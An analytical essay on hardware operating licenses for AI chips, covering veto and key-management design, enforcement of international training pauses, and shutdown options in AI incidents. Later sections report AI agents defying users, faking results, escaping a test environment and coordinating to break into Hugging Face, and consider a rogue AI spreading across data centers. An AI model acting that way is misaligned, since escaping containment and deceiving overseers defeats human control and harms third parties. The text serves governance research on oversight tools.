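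They also see an argument for letting a large majority overrule one state, because this could prevent a dangerous concentration of power. States might accept the risk of being overruled if none could predict which of them it would happen to. That seems unlikely when one country already has most of the world's AI computing power and can guess that the others would want to restrain it.

### When the issuers cannot agree

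If states fail to agree on renewing licenses, the chips stop working when the current licenses expire, whereas a failure to agree on a new treaty usually leaves the old arrangements in place. An issuer that wants nothing to change must therefore get agreement again every license term, while one that wants a concession only has to wait for the licenses to run out. Short licenses make an emergency stop faster but leave less time to settle a dispute.

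Aarne and Petrie examine this problem for expiring rules rather than for licenses. In their basic design, all the approving states must sign each new version of a chip's rules, which lasts for a limited time, such as three months. If the states cannot agree on the next version, every chip locks. Aarne and Petrie think this would make the system unstable and let a state demand excessive concessions.

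The proposed remedy is to let a majority, or even one state, extend the current version. For chip licensing, a new license might need signatures from all three blocs, while any one bloc could extend an existing license by a month, so the chips would keep running during a dispute.

Unfortunately, it would also abolish the veto. If any one bloc can keep extending licenses, the chips stop only when all three refuse, as if each license needed only one signature. Limiting extensions would be a compromise. If licenses lasted 30 days and a bloc could extend each of them once, for 30 more, a single objector could still stop the chips, but it might take 60 days. That would give the others an extra month to negotiate, but also an extra month to keep running the chips in a real emergency.

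States can also abuse extensions in secret. Suppose all the states agree on stricter rules after new evidence of danger. One of them publicly signs the new rules but secretly signs an extension of the old ones, and uses the extension in some of its data centers. The chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist. During a pause, a state could similarly join the public refusal and secretly extend its own licenses.

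Aarne and Petrie suggest three defenses, none of them complete. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extensions harder but brings back the original problem, since with three blocs any two could coerce the third by threatening to refuse. Chips could report which rules they are running and block any return to old ones, but a state might claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data center. Each signing key could sit inside a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs and never signs two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that system to future research.

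A different approach is to make deadlock less damaging by letting chips without a current license do limited work, as under the "baseline ruleset" described earlier. In RAND's version of licensing, according to Ansari, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would do about as much as 1,000 licensed ones. *Technical Options* warns that a generous baseline would weaken the scheme, while a very low one would hardly differ from a shutdown. If the baseline had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the chip owners' cooperation. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that major states would accept an indefinite ban on advanced AI research even if their other chips kept working.

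### A state that no longer needs the signatures

A mutual veto restrains each bloc only while its own chips need the others' signatures. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly dangerous case in which a state has secretly found a way around the lock. It could then refuse to sign everyone else's licenses. Their chips would stop as the licenses ran out, while its own kept working.

A bloc could gain an advantage over the others even if it freed only some of its chips from licensing. Suppose three blocs have equal numbers of licensed chips and one has secretly freed a fifth of its own. It refuses to sign renewals, and the others refuse in return. When the last license expires, only the freed chips are still running, a fifteenth of the original total. The bloc has given up four fifths of its computing power, but it controls all the computing power that remains, apart from chips that never needed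 a license.

The others might not realize that a state had freed its chips. That state could give the same public reason for refusing as one that was truly alarmed about AI, and most of its data centers would in fact be shut down.

If all three had to sign, this state could block renewal alone. If two of three signatures were enough, it would need an accomplice, and if one were enough, its refusal would have no effect. The rule that gives the strongest veto is therefore also the most exposed to this trick. Letting any one bloc extend licenses would protect the victims, but it would equally protect a state that the others had good reason to stop.

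How likely this is depends on how the lock fails. Physical tampering has to be done chip by chip, so it is slow and leaves time to notice. Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out a software flaw that would unlock large numbers of chips very quickly, and they think this possibility alone might keep major states from joining an agreement that uses chips to enforce its rules.

### Stolen and destroyed keys

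A thief who obtains k signing keys can make as many valid licenses as he likes, even if the real issuers refuse to sign. The theft might stay hidden until the crisis, when the issuers would stop signing and some of the chips would keep running. Requiring several signatures helps, because the thief must then break into several organizations. In his 2024 paper, Petrie suggests, for example, that two thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign.

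Destroyed keys can instead make a temporary stop permanent, because nobody can issue licenses if fewer than k usable keys remain. This is a particular danger when every issuer must sign, since an attacker could disable all the licensed chips in the world by destroying every copy of one bloc's key. The attacker would choose the bloc with the worst security, as would a thief when any one signature is enough.

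A bloc could also deliberately destroy its own key. If every issuer had to sign, no later government could then reverse the bloc's refusal, and even threatening to do so might give the bloc strong bargaining power.

Backup copies of a key protect against its destruction, but as Shamir pointed out, each extra copy is another thing to steal. Petrie recommends keeping keys and their backups in hardware security modules, hardened devices that sign messages without revealing the key. He also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a theft affects only some of them. This would also limit the damage if someone destroyed a key.

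### The chip maker's separate key

In Petrie's firmware design, the chip maker could restart the chips by itself even if every issuer refused to renew their licenses. The firmware contains the issuers' public keys, and the chip accepts any sufficiently recent firmware that the maker has signed with its own key. The maker could release a version that recognizes different issuers or leaves out the license check. Petrie adds that someone who stole the maker's key, or an employee who slipped a backdoor into the firmware, could also restart the chips without the issuers.

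Carmakers already face this problem. According to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), the security of a whole fleet depends on strict control of the keys that sign its software, because anyone who obtains them could send malicious updates that the cars would accept as genuine.

The maker's power to overrule the issuers would be useful if the issuers' keys were destroyed, because the maker could release firmware with new keys and restore the chips. If the public keys were built into the circuit, as in Petrie's security blocks, a firmware update could not replace them, so the maker could not overrule the issuers or restore the chips.

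For chips that still rely on firmware, *Technical Options* proposes that k of n parties approve each update, as they might approve a license. It also suggests that every license specify the oldest firmware version it will work with. Owners would then have to install new firmware to keep their chips running, so a state could not avoid a new restriction by ignoring the update.

Petrie wants to keep chip makers out of licensing decisions because they have a conflict of interest. A company that refused its own customers would attract bad publicity, so it might approve requests it should reject. He also wants outsiders to review and attack the design, since the makers would want to keep it cheap and avoid disrupting customers. A maker might also use licenses for purposes unrelated to safety. Sastry and colleagues mention that chip producers could use remote enforcement to punish violations of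 their own terms of service.

Petrie would still let makers distribute approved licenses from their existing servers, which would save the regulator work. A maker that held back a license could cause a delay, but the owner could get the same file directly from the issuer, and the chip would accept it.

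## Could it enforce an international pause on AI training?

If states agreed to stop training more powerful AI models for a time, issuers could enforce the pause by refusing renewals to anyone who kept training them, or to everyone at once. But a refusal would also stop work that the agreement allows.

### Two plans for a pause

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives licensing its most direct role in a pause. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of measures to prevent any training run that exceeds an agreed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a typical first ceiling. Each measure needs governance to set the rules, enforcement to prevent or punish violations, and verification to check compliance afterwards. The paper compares this to income tax, where the tax code sets the rates,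 employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later look for evasion.

The paper's licensing measure resembles Petrie's metered license, but gives each chip a quota of FLOP instead of clock cycles. Renewal could be automatic in normal times, but the regulator could refuse it if, for example, the chip had moved to a prohibited country.

A quota on each chip does not by itself limit a training run, because a run uses many chips. An Nvidia H100 running at half its rated 8-bit speed does about 10^15 FLOP a second. To keep 100,000 of them below 10^25 FLOP in total, the regulator could allow each chip only 10^20 FLOP, or about 28 hours of work. Owners would then need new licenses almost daily for ordinary inference as well, and the regulator would need something other than the meter readings to tell whether the old licenses had been used for training or inference.

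In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

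Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, training on 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the upper limit, so the chip rule fits that limit fairly well. But training on the same chips could reach the lower limit in a week, and no inspector would be there to notice.

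Scher and colleagues list export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans as measures against violators, and say the coalition would "disrupt" the development of superintelligence if it had to. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would come later, mainly to let owners do more safe work with fewer inspections. This order makes sense because inspections can begin before the new hardware is ready.

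Limits this low would also be hard to enforce by refusing renewals. A cluster of 100,000 H100s passes the 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours, far less than any practical license term. With 30-day licenses and no spares, it could still perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP after renewals stopped, or 130 times the limit. Mass non-renewal might help keep a long pause in place, but inspectors would have to enforce the pause for the first month.

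### What the AI companies asked for in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures the next day, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers wanted the means to slow development if necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and their statement does not mention chips.

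Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many AI company leaders think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but no company can slow down alone without falling behind. On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a solution. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, according to Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026).

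Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training. In November he went further and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

None of these calls is for operating licenses. Amodei comes closest, since he wants to keep export controls on China, but those would not stop the chips already there. He relies on the evaluators to check that companies keep their promises. Licensing might count as one of the "tools" in the July statement, but refusing renewals shuts chips off, which is a poor way to limit the pace of AI development. An issuer could ration computing power by granting smaller metered allowances, but this would cut inference along with training.

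Licensing would also need support from governments and chip makers, which in 2026 were less enthusiastic than the AI companies. Nvidia would have to build most of the locks, but its head, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days before Amodei's essay, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

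China's position is a further obstacle. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

### Stopping training without stopping everything else

Refusing to renew licenses worldwide would stop chatbots, medical software and scientific computing, as well as the training runs it was aimed at. Governments would be reluctant to order this and would face strong pressure to reverse it. Researchers have suggested several ways to limit what gets shut down.

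One option is to refuse renewals only to large clusters. This needs no extra technology on the chip, but the issuer must know which chips are in which data center. By Liang's figures, the largest sites hold only about a quarter of the world's computing power, so a refusal limited to them would spare most of the rest. But the definition of "large" depends on the training limit. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. To enforce that limit, the issuer would have to refuse renewals to nearly every AI data center or put inspectors in the ones it spared.

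A second approach restricts the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip answering a user's question mostly sends out short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text but would be too slow for training across several groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to watch the cables. An issuer could make such limits a condition of renewal.

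This method has weakened since it was proposed in 2024. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for distributed training about a hundredfold, with similar results. A single group of 128 H100s could also reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months. The method suits a higher limit, such as 10^25 FLOP, which the group would need two and a half years to reach.

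An issuer could instead create separate classes of license, one for research and development and another for running finished models (inference). In an emergency, it would stop renewing only the research licenses. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar split for vetoes. But if the same chip can do both jobs, an owner could train a model on chips with inference licenses. Enforcing the split would require either inspectors or chips that cannot train efficiently. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates inference-only hardware as "medium" in readiness, meaning it still needs significant work. Such hardware would not restrict general-purpose chips already in use.

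Another option is the baseline ruleset for chips without a current license, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. They would cap clusters at roughly the size a malicious group could obtain anyway, but they expect this to be very hard to build into the first versions of the technology.

RAND's cruder baseline of slowing chips to 1% of normal speed would not enforce MIRI's limit. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days if they could still work together.

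The most precise method is to limit individual training runs. A secure processor next to each AI chip would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how much computation had gone into it. The processors could add up these receipts and stop a model's training at the agreed limit without interrupting other work. An owner might still try to divide a large run into smaller ones that each looked legal.

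| Method | What could continue | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse large clusters | Work at smaller sites | Needs licensing and a record of where chips are; inspections could begin now |
| Limit connections | Inference in small groups of chips | Under a year, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* |
| Separate license classes | Running finished models | Needs inspectors or inference-only chips ("medium") |
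| Permitted baseline | Small clusters and approved models | Needs a secure enclosure and probably a later version of it |
| Limit each training run | All work below the limit | Several years of research |

Assessments of licensing vary. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls a firmware version easy to introduce, but gives it a low score for resistance to tampering. Barnett and colleagues place control through special hardware features in their lowest category, for technology without a working prototype, and give their highest grade to controls at the data center level. Both assessments seem right. Engineers could soon build a licensing system with weak protection against tampering, but a pause between rival states would need strong protection.

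A pause that exempted everything resembling inference could leave open an important route to more capable models. After a model's main training run, developers give it further training, called post-training. Much of this now consists of having the model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, so most of the computation looks like inference. Scher and Thiergart warned that agreements might one day have to cover both inference and post-training.

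### A pause kept by verification alone

States could also agree on a pause without giving anyone the power to stop the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a verification-based agreement in which each state proves to the others that it is following the rules. If one state breaks them, the others retaliate in other ways, and would probably stop following the rules too.

Scher and Thiergart explain how a data center's operator might prove that it had not done a forbidden training run. The operator would keep a register of all its jobs, and a verifier would repeat a sample of them on computers that both sides trusted. The operator would then have to show that any unaccounted-for chip time was too short for a forbidden run. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a run of that size would take 0.3% of a year's capacity on 10,000 H100s, so the register would have to account for over 99.7% of the chips' time.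 With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to account for about 97%.

Many of these methods also need years of research, though Scher and Thiergart think physical access to data centers can often substitute for the missing technology. Verification has the great advantage of letting permitted work continue, and it gives governments no new way to shut down an opponent's chips. Its main weakness is that every party keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could all start forbidden training runs at once, and Aarne and Petrie expect the resulting race to be very fast and dangerous.

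Licensing could support an international pause when a government reports chips as lost and others suspect it is hiding them, which Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". If the issuers could prove they had refused licenses to those chips, the other states would have less reason to worry. This seems a better use of licensing in a pause than a general refusal, because it does not burden honest owners. It would work only if the government holding the chips could not break the lock.

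### Would either side cheat?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival blocs would keep to an agreement. If both cooperate, they keep the present balance of power, which each values at 1. If one secretly breaks the agreement, the other eventually notices and both race to build the most powerful AI. The race ends either in a catastrophe for everyone or with one bloc winning and the other losing. Catastrophe and losing are both worth 0.

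Let the value of cooperating be 1 and the value of winning the race be W. Let p be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the first bloc to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. The expected value of defecting is then W × (1 − p) × q, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo, the first defector has up to a 75% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. They conclude that both sides could be motivated to cooperate. But at exactly 75% and 10%, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125 times the status quo, slightly more than cooperating, so the example is at the edge of stability. The agreement is stable only if the chance of winning is below 74%, the figure their appendix gives, or the risk of catastrophe is above 11%.

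The appendix also mistakenly says that cooperation is stable, whatever the first defector's chance of winning, if p is greater than 1/W. Setting q to 1 in the formula shows that the condition should be p > 1 − 1/W. If winning is worth 1.5, the risk must be above 33%, not 67%, so the error makes agreements look harder to sustain than they are. If winning is worth more than 2, the error makes them look easier to sustain.

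The table gives the highest chance of winning that the first defector can have if the agreement is to remain stable.

| Value of winning | 5% risk | 10% risk | 33% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | any | any |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% | any |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% | 15% | 20% |

If the other bloc notices at once, the first defector has about a 50% chance of winning, so even perfect detection would not be enough where the table shows a figure below 50%. Aarne and Petrie say that states would value winning at somewhere between 2 and 10 if they valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. They assume 1.5 because states may care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. The result depends mostly on this assumption about what governments want, which no chip design can change.

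The 10% risk estimate has somewhat better support. Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise the figure because they expect an uncontrolled race to be more dangerous than average and think it could cause other disasters, such as a great-power war.

The model also assumes that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Suppose losing is worth 0.3 and the first defector has a 70% chance of winning. With the other values unchanged, the value of defecting rises from 0.945 to 1.026, which makes a stable agreement unstable.

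Suspicion could also break the agreement, even if neither side wanted to cheat. Suppose a pause that holds is worth 1 to each bloc, and whoever defects first has a 70% chance of winning. Defecting first is then worth 0.945 and being second is worth 0.405, so a bloc does better by defecting once it puts the chance that its rival will defect first above about 9%. If faster detection cuts the first defector's chance of winning to 55%, that threshold rises to about 66%. Good verification may therefore matter more for reassuring the blocs than for deterring a determined cheat.

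A pause enforced by stopping all licensed chips would be harder to sustain in this model, because each bloc would lose inference as well as training. If that made cooperation worth 0.9 instead of 1, the first defector's chance of winning would have to stay below 67%, rather than 74%, for the pause to hold. A narrower stop should make it easier to keep both blocs in the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be more stable than having all chips enforce a common set of rules, because verification leaves the honest side free to respond. Under verification, a bloc that catches its rival cheating can start using its own chips without restriction the same day. If the chips enforce the rules, a bloc that has secretly learned to bypass the rules can race ahead while its rival is still looking for a way to unlock its own chips, which raises the first defector's chance of winning.

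Under licensing, the honest bloc could respond almost as quickly as under verification if any one signature were enough, but not if it also needed the cheat's signature.

If a few hours of forbidden computing could give one side a decisive advantage, common rules would be more stable than verification, because nobody would have time to respond to a violation. Aarne and Petrie thought such a rapid advantage implausible in April 2025. In his September essay, Amodei describes AI as advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, which makes their assumption less safe, although gaining a decisive advantage within hours would still be extremely fast.

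Under the same model, a bloc that has an 80% chance of winning outside the agreement and values winning at 1.5 would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing bloc could offer concessions to make cooperation more attractive. But if Salib is right about China, it would be unlikely to offer any that kept it permanently in second place.

### Ending a pause

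If a license needed every party's signature, any one state could prolong a pause indefinitely, so the parties would do well to agree in advance on the conditions for ending it.

People who want to slow AI disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to last until researchers have solved critical AI safety problems, which could take decades. They cite a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for developing it and "broad scientific consensus" that doing so would be safe. These conditions are hard to measure, and a state losing money or influence because of the pause could easily argue that they had been met.

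Aarne and Petrie describe a more gradual end to a pause. After a major incident persuaded governments to pause research on the most powerful AI, chips with built-in rules would at first block every large computation. The authorities would then add exceptions for work they had found safe. The new chips would go first to data centers that ran approved models, and research would move to the new chips later. Updates could only loosen the rules, so owners could accept them without worrying about new restrictions.

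The drawback is that the authorities could not tighten the rules to correct a mistake, or force owners to install a security fix. Operating licenses avoid this problem, because the issuer can refuse the next renewal. But then owners lose the assurance that made them willing to accept the updates.

A pause could also end with a sudden jump in capability if companies kept buying chips during it. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. Companies would have good reason to keep buying chips if the pause allowed inference, though they would be unlikely to buy chips they could not run. When the pause ended, they could put all the new chips into training at once. Raising the training limit gradually would help. So would halting chip production, and Barnett and colleagues think rival states could easily check that it had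 stopped.

### What better algorithms would do

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little under seven years. By then, a pause with a fixed limit would permit what it had originally banned. If the amount halved every six months, the same drop would take just over three years.

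*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, using broad tests of AI capability. Whenever a model reached a given score with less computation than earlier models needed, the panel could lower the limit. This would work for a while, but each reduction would bring more small clusters and ordinary research under control.

A complete refusal does not depend on a FLOP limit, so better algorithms would not weaken it on licensed chips, but they would make unlicensed chips more useful. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, after four years 5% of the original computing power could do what had once taken 80%. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would also ban some research on algorithms, using interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. Researchers can do such work on a few chips, or partly on paper, so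 no license system could stop all of it.

Stopping inference would slow some of this research, because AI systems increasingly do it themselves. Amodei attributes the acceleration in 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If a pause blocked large training runs but not inference, companies could keep using millions of chips to develop better algorithms, then apply them when training resumed. Barnett and colleagues suggest having developers instruct their models not to help with such research. They consider this method technically ready, but other states would still need a way to check that developers had used it.

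## Would it help in a dangerous AI incident?

Governments can agree in advance on the date a pause begins, but a dangerous incident may be under way before anyone notices it. Someone then has to work out which chips are involved and decide to refuse renewals. The existing licenses start to run out only after that, so the license term is just one part of the delay. How much non-renewal would help depends mostly on whether someone who can stop the AI faster knows where it is running.

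### A model misbehaving at a cooperative company

AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, already do things their developers don't want. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

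A developer that runs the agent on its own chips can end the program, cancel its passwords or switch off the machines. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behavior. If staff cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the work. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. Like an operating license, this would stop the AI when a person fails to act, but it would stop only the suspect job.

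If customers are using the model, the developer can withdraw it. Perez recounts that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with a government order in June 2026, and withdrew two models from everyone. A cloud company can also suspend a customer's account or reduce the number of chips the customer may use, which Ansari rates as possible today. But the developer can still run a withdrawn model internally.

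Non-renewal would be slower than any of these, so its main use here is as a backstop. If an AI took over the software managing a cluster and blocked the operator's commands, the chips would still stop when their licenses expired, but cutting the power would stop them much sooner. Non-renewal matters more if the company refuses to cooperate and the government cannot get into the building.

There seems to be a shortage of ways to stop agents. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the AI in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents and mostly legal authority for informational and economic harms. A tool that ends one job would suit most such cases better than one that stops every job on a chip.

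### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that communicated through a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

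The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What happened | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about agents in the test environment | OpenAI, whose on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 5 | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server, and shut the server down | OpenAI, which resumed testing on July 7 |
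| July 8 | Agents reached the internet | OpenAI, if it had noticed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI, if it had noticed, or Hugging Face on its own systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, source unknown | Hugging Face had already stopped it |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and trace the intrusion to its own agents | OpenAI |
| July 23 | Staff reported that all work using the main model's family had stopped | OpenAI |
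| July 29 | OpenAI found and stopped one more version of the model | OpenAI |

If OpenAI's chips had needed weekly licenses and had no spare ones, refusing to renew them from June 27 would have stopped all the chips by July 4, a week before the break-in. But an issuer would have had no reason to refuse. OpenAI's staff had investigated the alert and seen no need to end even one test, so they would have been very unlikely to ask a regulator to stop a data center.

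By July 11, refusing to renew licenses would have been too late. Within 13 hours of first running code on a Hugging Face server, the agents had administrator-level control in several of the company's clusters. In that time, a refusal would have stopped about 8% of chips on weekly licenses, or 2% of chips on monthly ones, if the expiry dates were evenly spread. Licenses lasting 12 hours would have stopped all the chips, but only just within that time.

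The issuer would also have had to know whose chips to stop. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model was behind the attack. It could still fix the flaws, rebuild the affected machines and cancel the stolen passwords without knowing where the agents were running. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Until then, an issuer could have stopped the agents only by refusing to renew everyone's licenses.

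Refusing to renew licenses on the day of the announcement would have come too late to stop much. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of July 12, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity on the message board fell sharply toward the end of July 13. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the intrusion.

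Non-renewal might have helped with the cleanup. If an issuer had stopped renewing weekly licenses for OpenAI's research chips on July 20, the last licenses would have expired on July 27, four days after OpenAI's main shutdown but two days before the company found the version it had overlooked. Non-renewal can stop a forgotten copy because it doesn't require a complete list of what is running. However, it would also have stopped all other research on the same chips. If the issuer couldn't tell research chips from those serving customers, it would have had to stop everything OpenAI ran.

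Stopping the chips would also have left some of the intrusion in place. The agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. It did not need an AI chip, so it would have kept running after the agents stopped, until Hugging Face removed it.

The incident is fairly strong evidence that late detection was a bigger problem than the lack of an off-switch. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, and it says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

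### Stolen model weights at unknown sites

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model, and its developer cannot switch off the copy. If the thief rents chips from a cloud company, that company can close the account once somebody identifies it. Ansari points out that the customer may then move to a provider in a less regulated country, and that cloud controls do not apply to chips the thief owns.

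If someone ran a stolen AI model on their own licensed chips, the issuer could disable those chips by refusing to renew their operating licenses. But the issuer cannot tell from a renewal request which model a chip is running. Unless investigators can link the theft to particular chips, the issuer would have to either renew the thief's licenses along with everyone else's or refuse them all.

Refusing everyone might not work either, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on 16 H100s with some memory to spare. If licensing had covered 95% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, the remaining million H100-equivalents could have held about 60,000 copies, and the thief needs only one. Even MIRI's draft treaty would leave a cluster of 16 H100s unmonitored.

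Aarne and Petrie's suggested exemption for small clusters would have a similar effect. It is reasonable for a limit on training, but it would let a thief run a small stolen model without a license. A rule that allowed only approved models would prevent this, if the chip could reliably recognize them.

It would be better to prevent the theft of the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one data center with strong security and monitoring it closely, since it is hard to find and watch every copy of a model once it has spread. Another idea is to build models that run only on particular hardware. If that hardware also needed a license, a thief could not simply move the model to an unlicensed chip. Barnett and colleagues put such models in their lowest category of readiness.

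### An AI spread over many data centers

If an AI had copied itself to data centers in several countries, its developer's off-switch would stop only some copies. In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the others by their internet addresses or with tools that recognize AI-written text. They also suggest slowing the AI's spread by having cloud companies, banks and online job sites check their customers' identities. They think shutting the AI down would be technically fairly straightforward if it ran only in data centers, but perhaps impossible if it had reached large numbers of personal computers.

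Cutting the power is probably the quickest way to shut down a site whose location is known, although large data centers have batteries and generators that someone must also turn off. It also shuts down machines that have no AI chips, and cutting power to a site abroad requires the help of that country's government.

Non-renewal could stop copies of a rogue AI on licensed chips everywhere without anyone tracing them. That is an advantage, and RAND's research shows that the other worldwide options are poor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

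One option is to shut down the internet by interfering with the systems that route its traffic and look up its addresses, or by disconnecting key equipment. This would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate. But Vermeer expects formidable practical obstacles and severe disruption to essential services. The shutdown would also probably be incomplete, because the internet has so many alternative routes.

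Another option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that strong pulses over the whole contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. A metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse about tenfold, so the data centers might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate with their own nuclear weapons.

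The third option is to release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources. Vermeer considers this speculative, partly because people might lose control of these programs too. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. He leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to data centers.

| Tool | Speed once ordered | What it needs | Main side effect |
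|---|---|---|---|
| Operator ends the job | Minutes, if the software still works | A cooperative operator | Loss of that job's work |
| Withdraw customer access | Hours or less | The developer or cloud company | Customers lose the model |
| Cut a data center's power | Almost immediate once backup power is off | The location and physical access | Everything in the building stops |
| Mass non-renewal | Up to one license term, or longer with spares | Locks fitted years earlier | Every use of the refused chips stops |
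| Shut down the internet | Uncertain | Control of key systems around the world | Essential services fail |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Immediate for each explosion, but many are needed | Nuclear weapons | Ruined power grids and possible nuclear war |

Non-renewal looks mild compared with the options in the last two rows, and it leaves the chips undamaged. But it gives a spreading AI time to escape, because until the licenses ran out, the AI could use the chips to copy itself to machines that need no license. Aarne and Petrie want enforcement mechanisms only on specialized AI chips, never on people's own devices. That is a sensible limit on government power, but it means the AI might still be able to run on personal computers.

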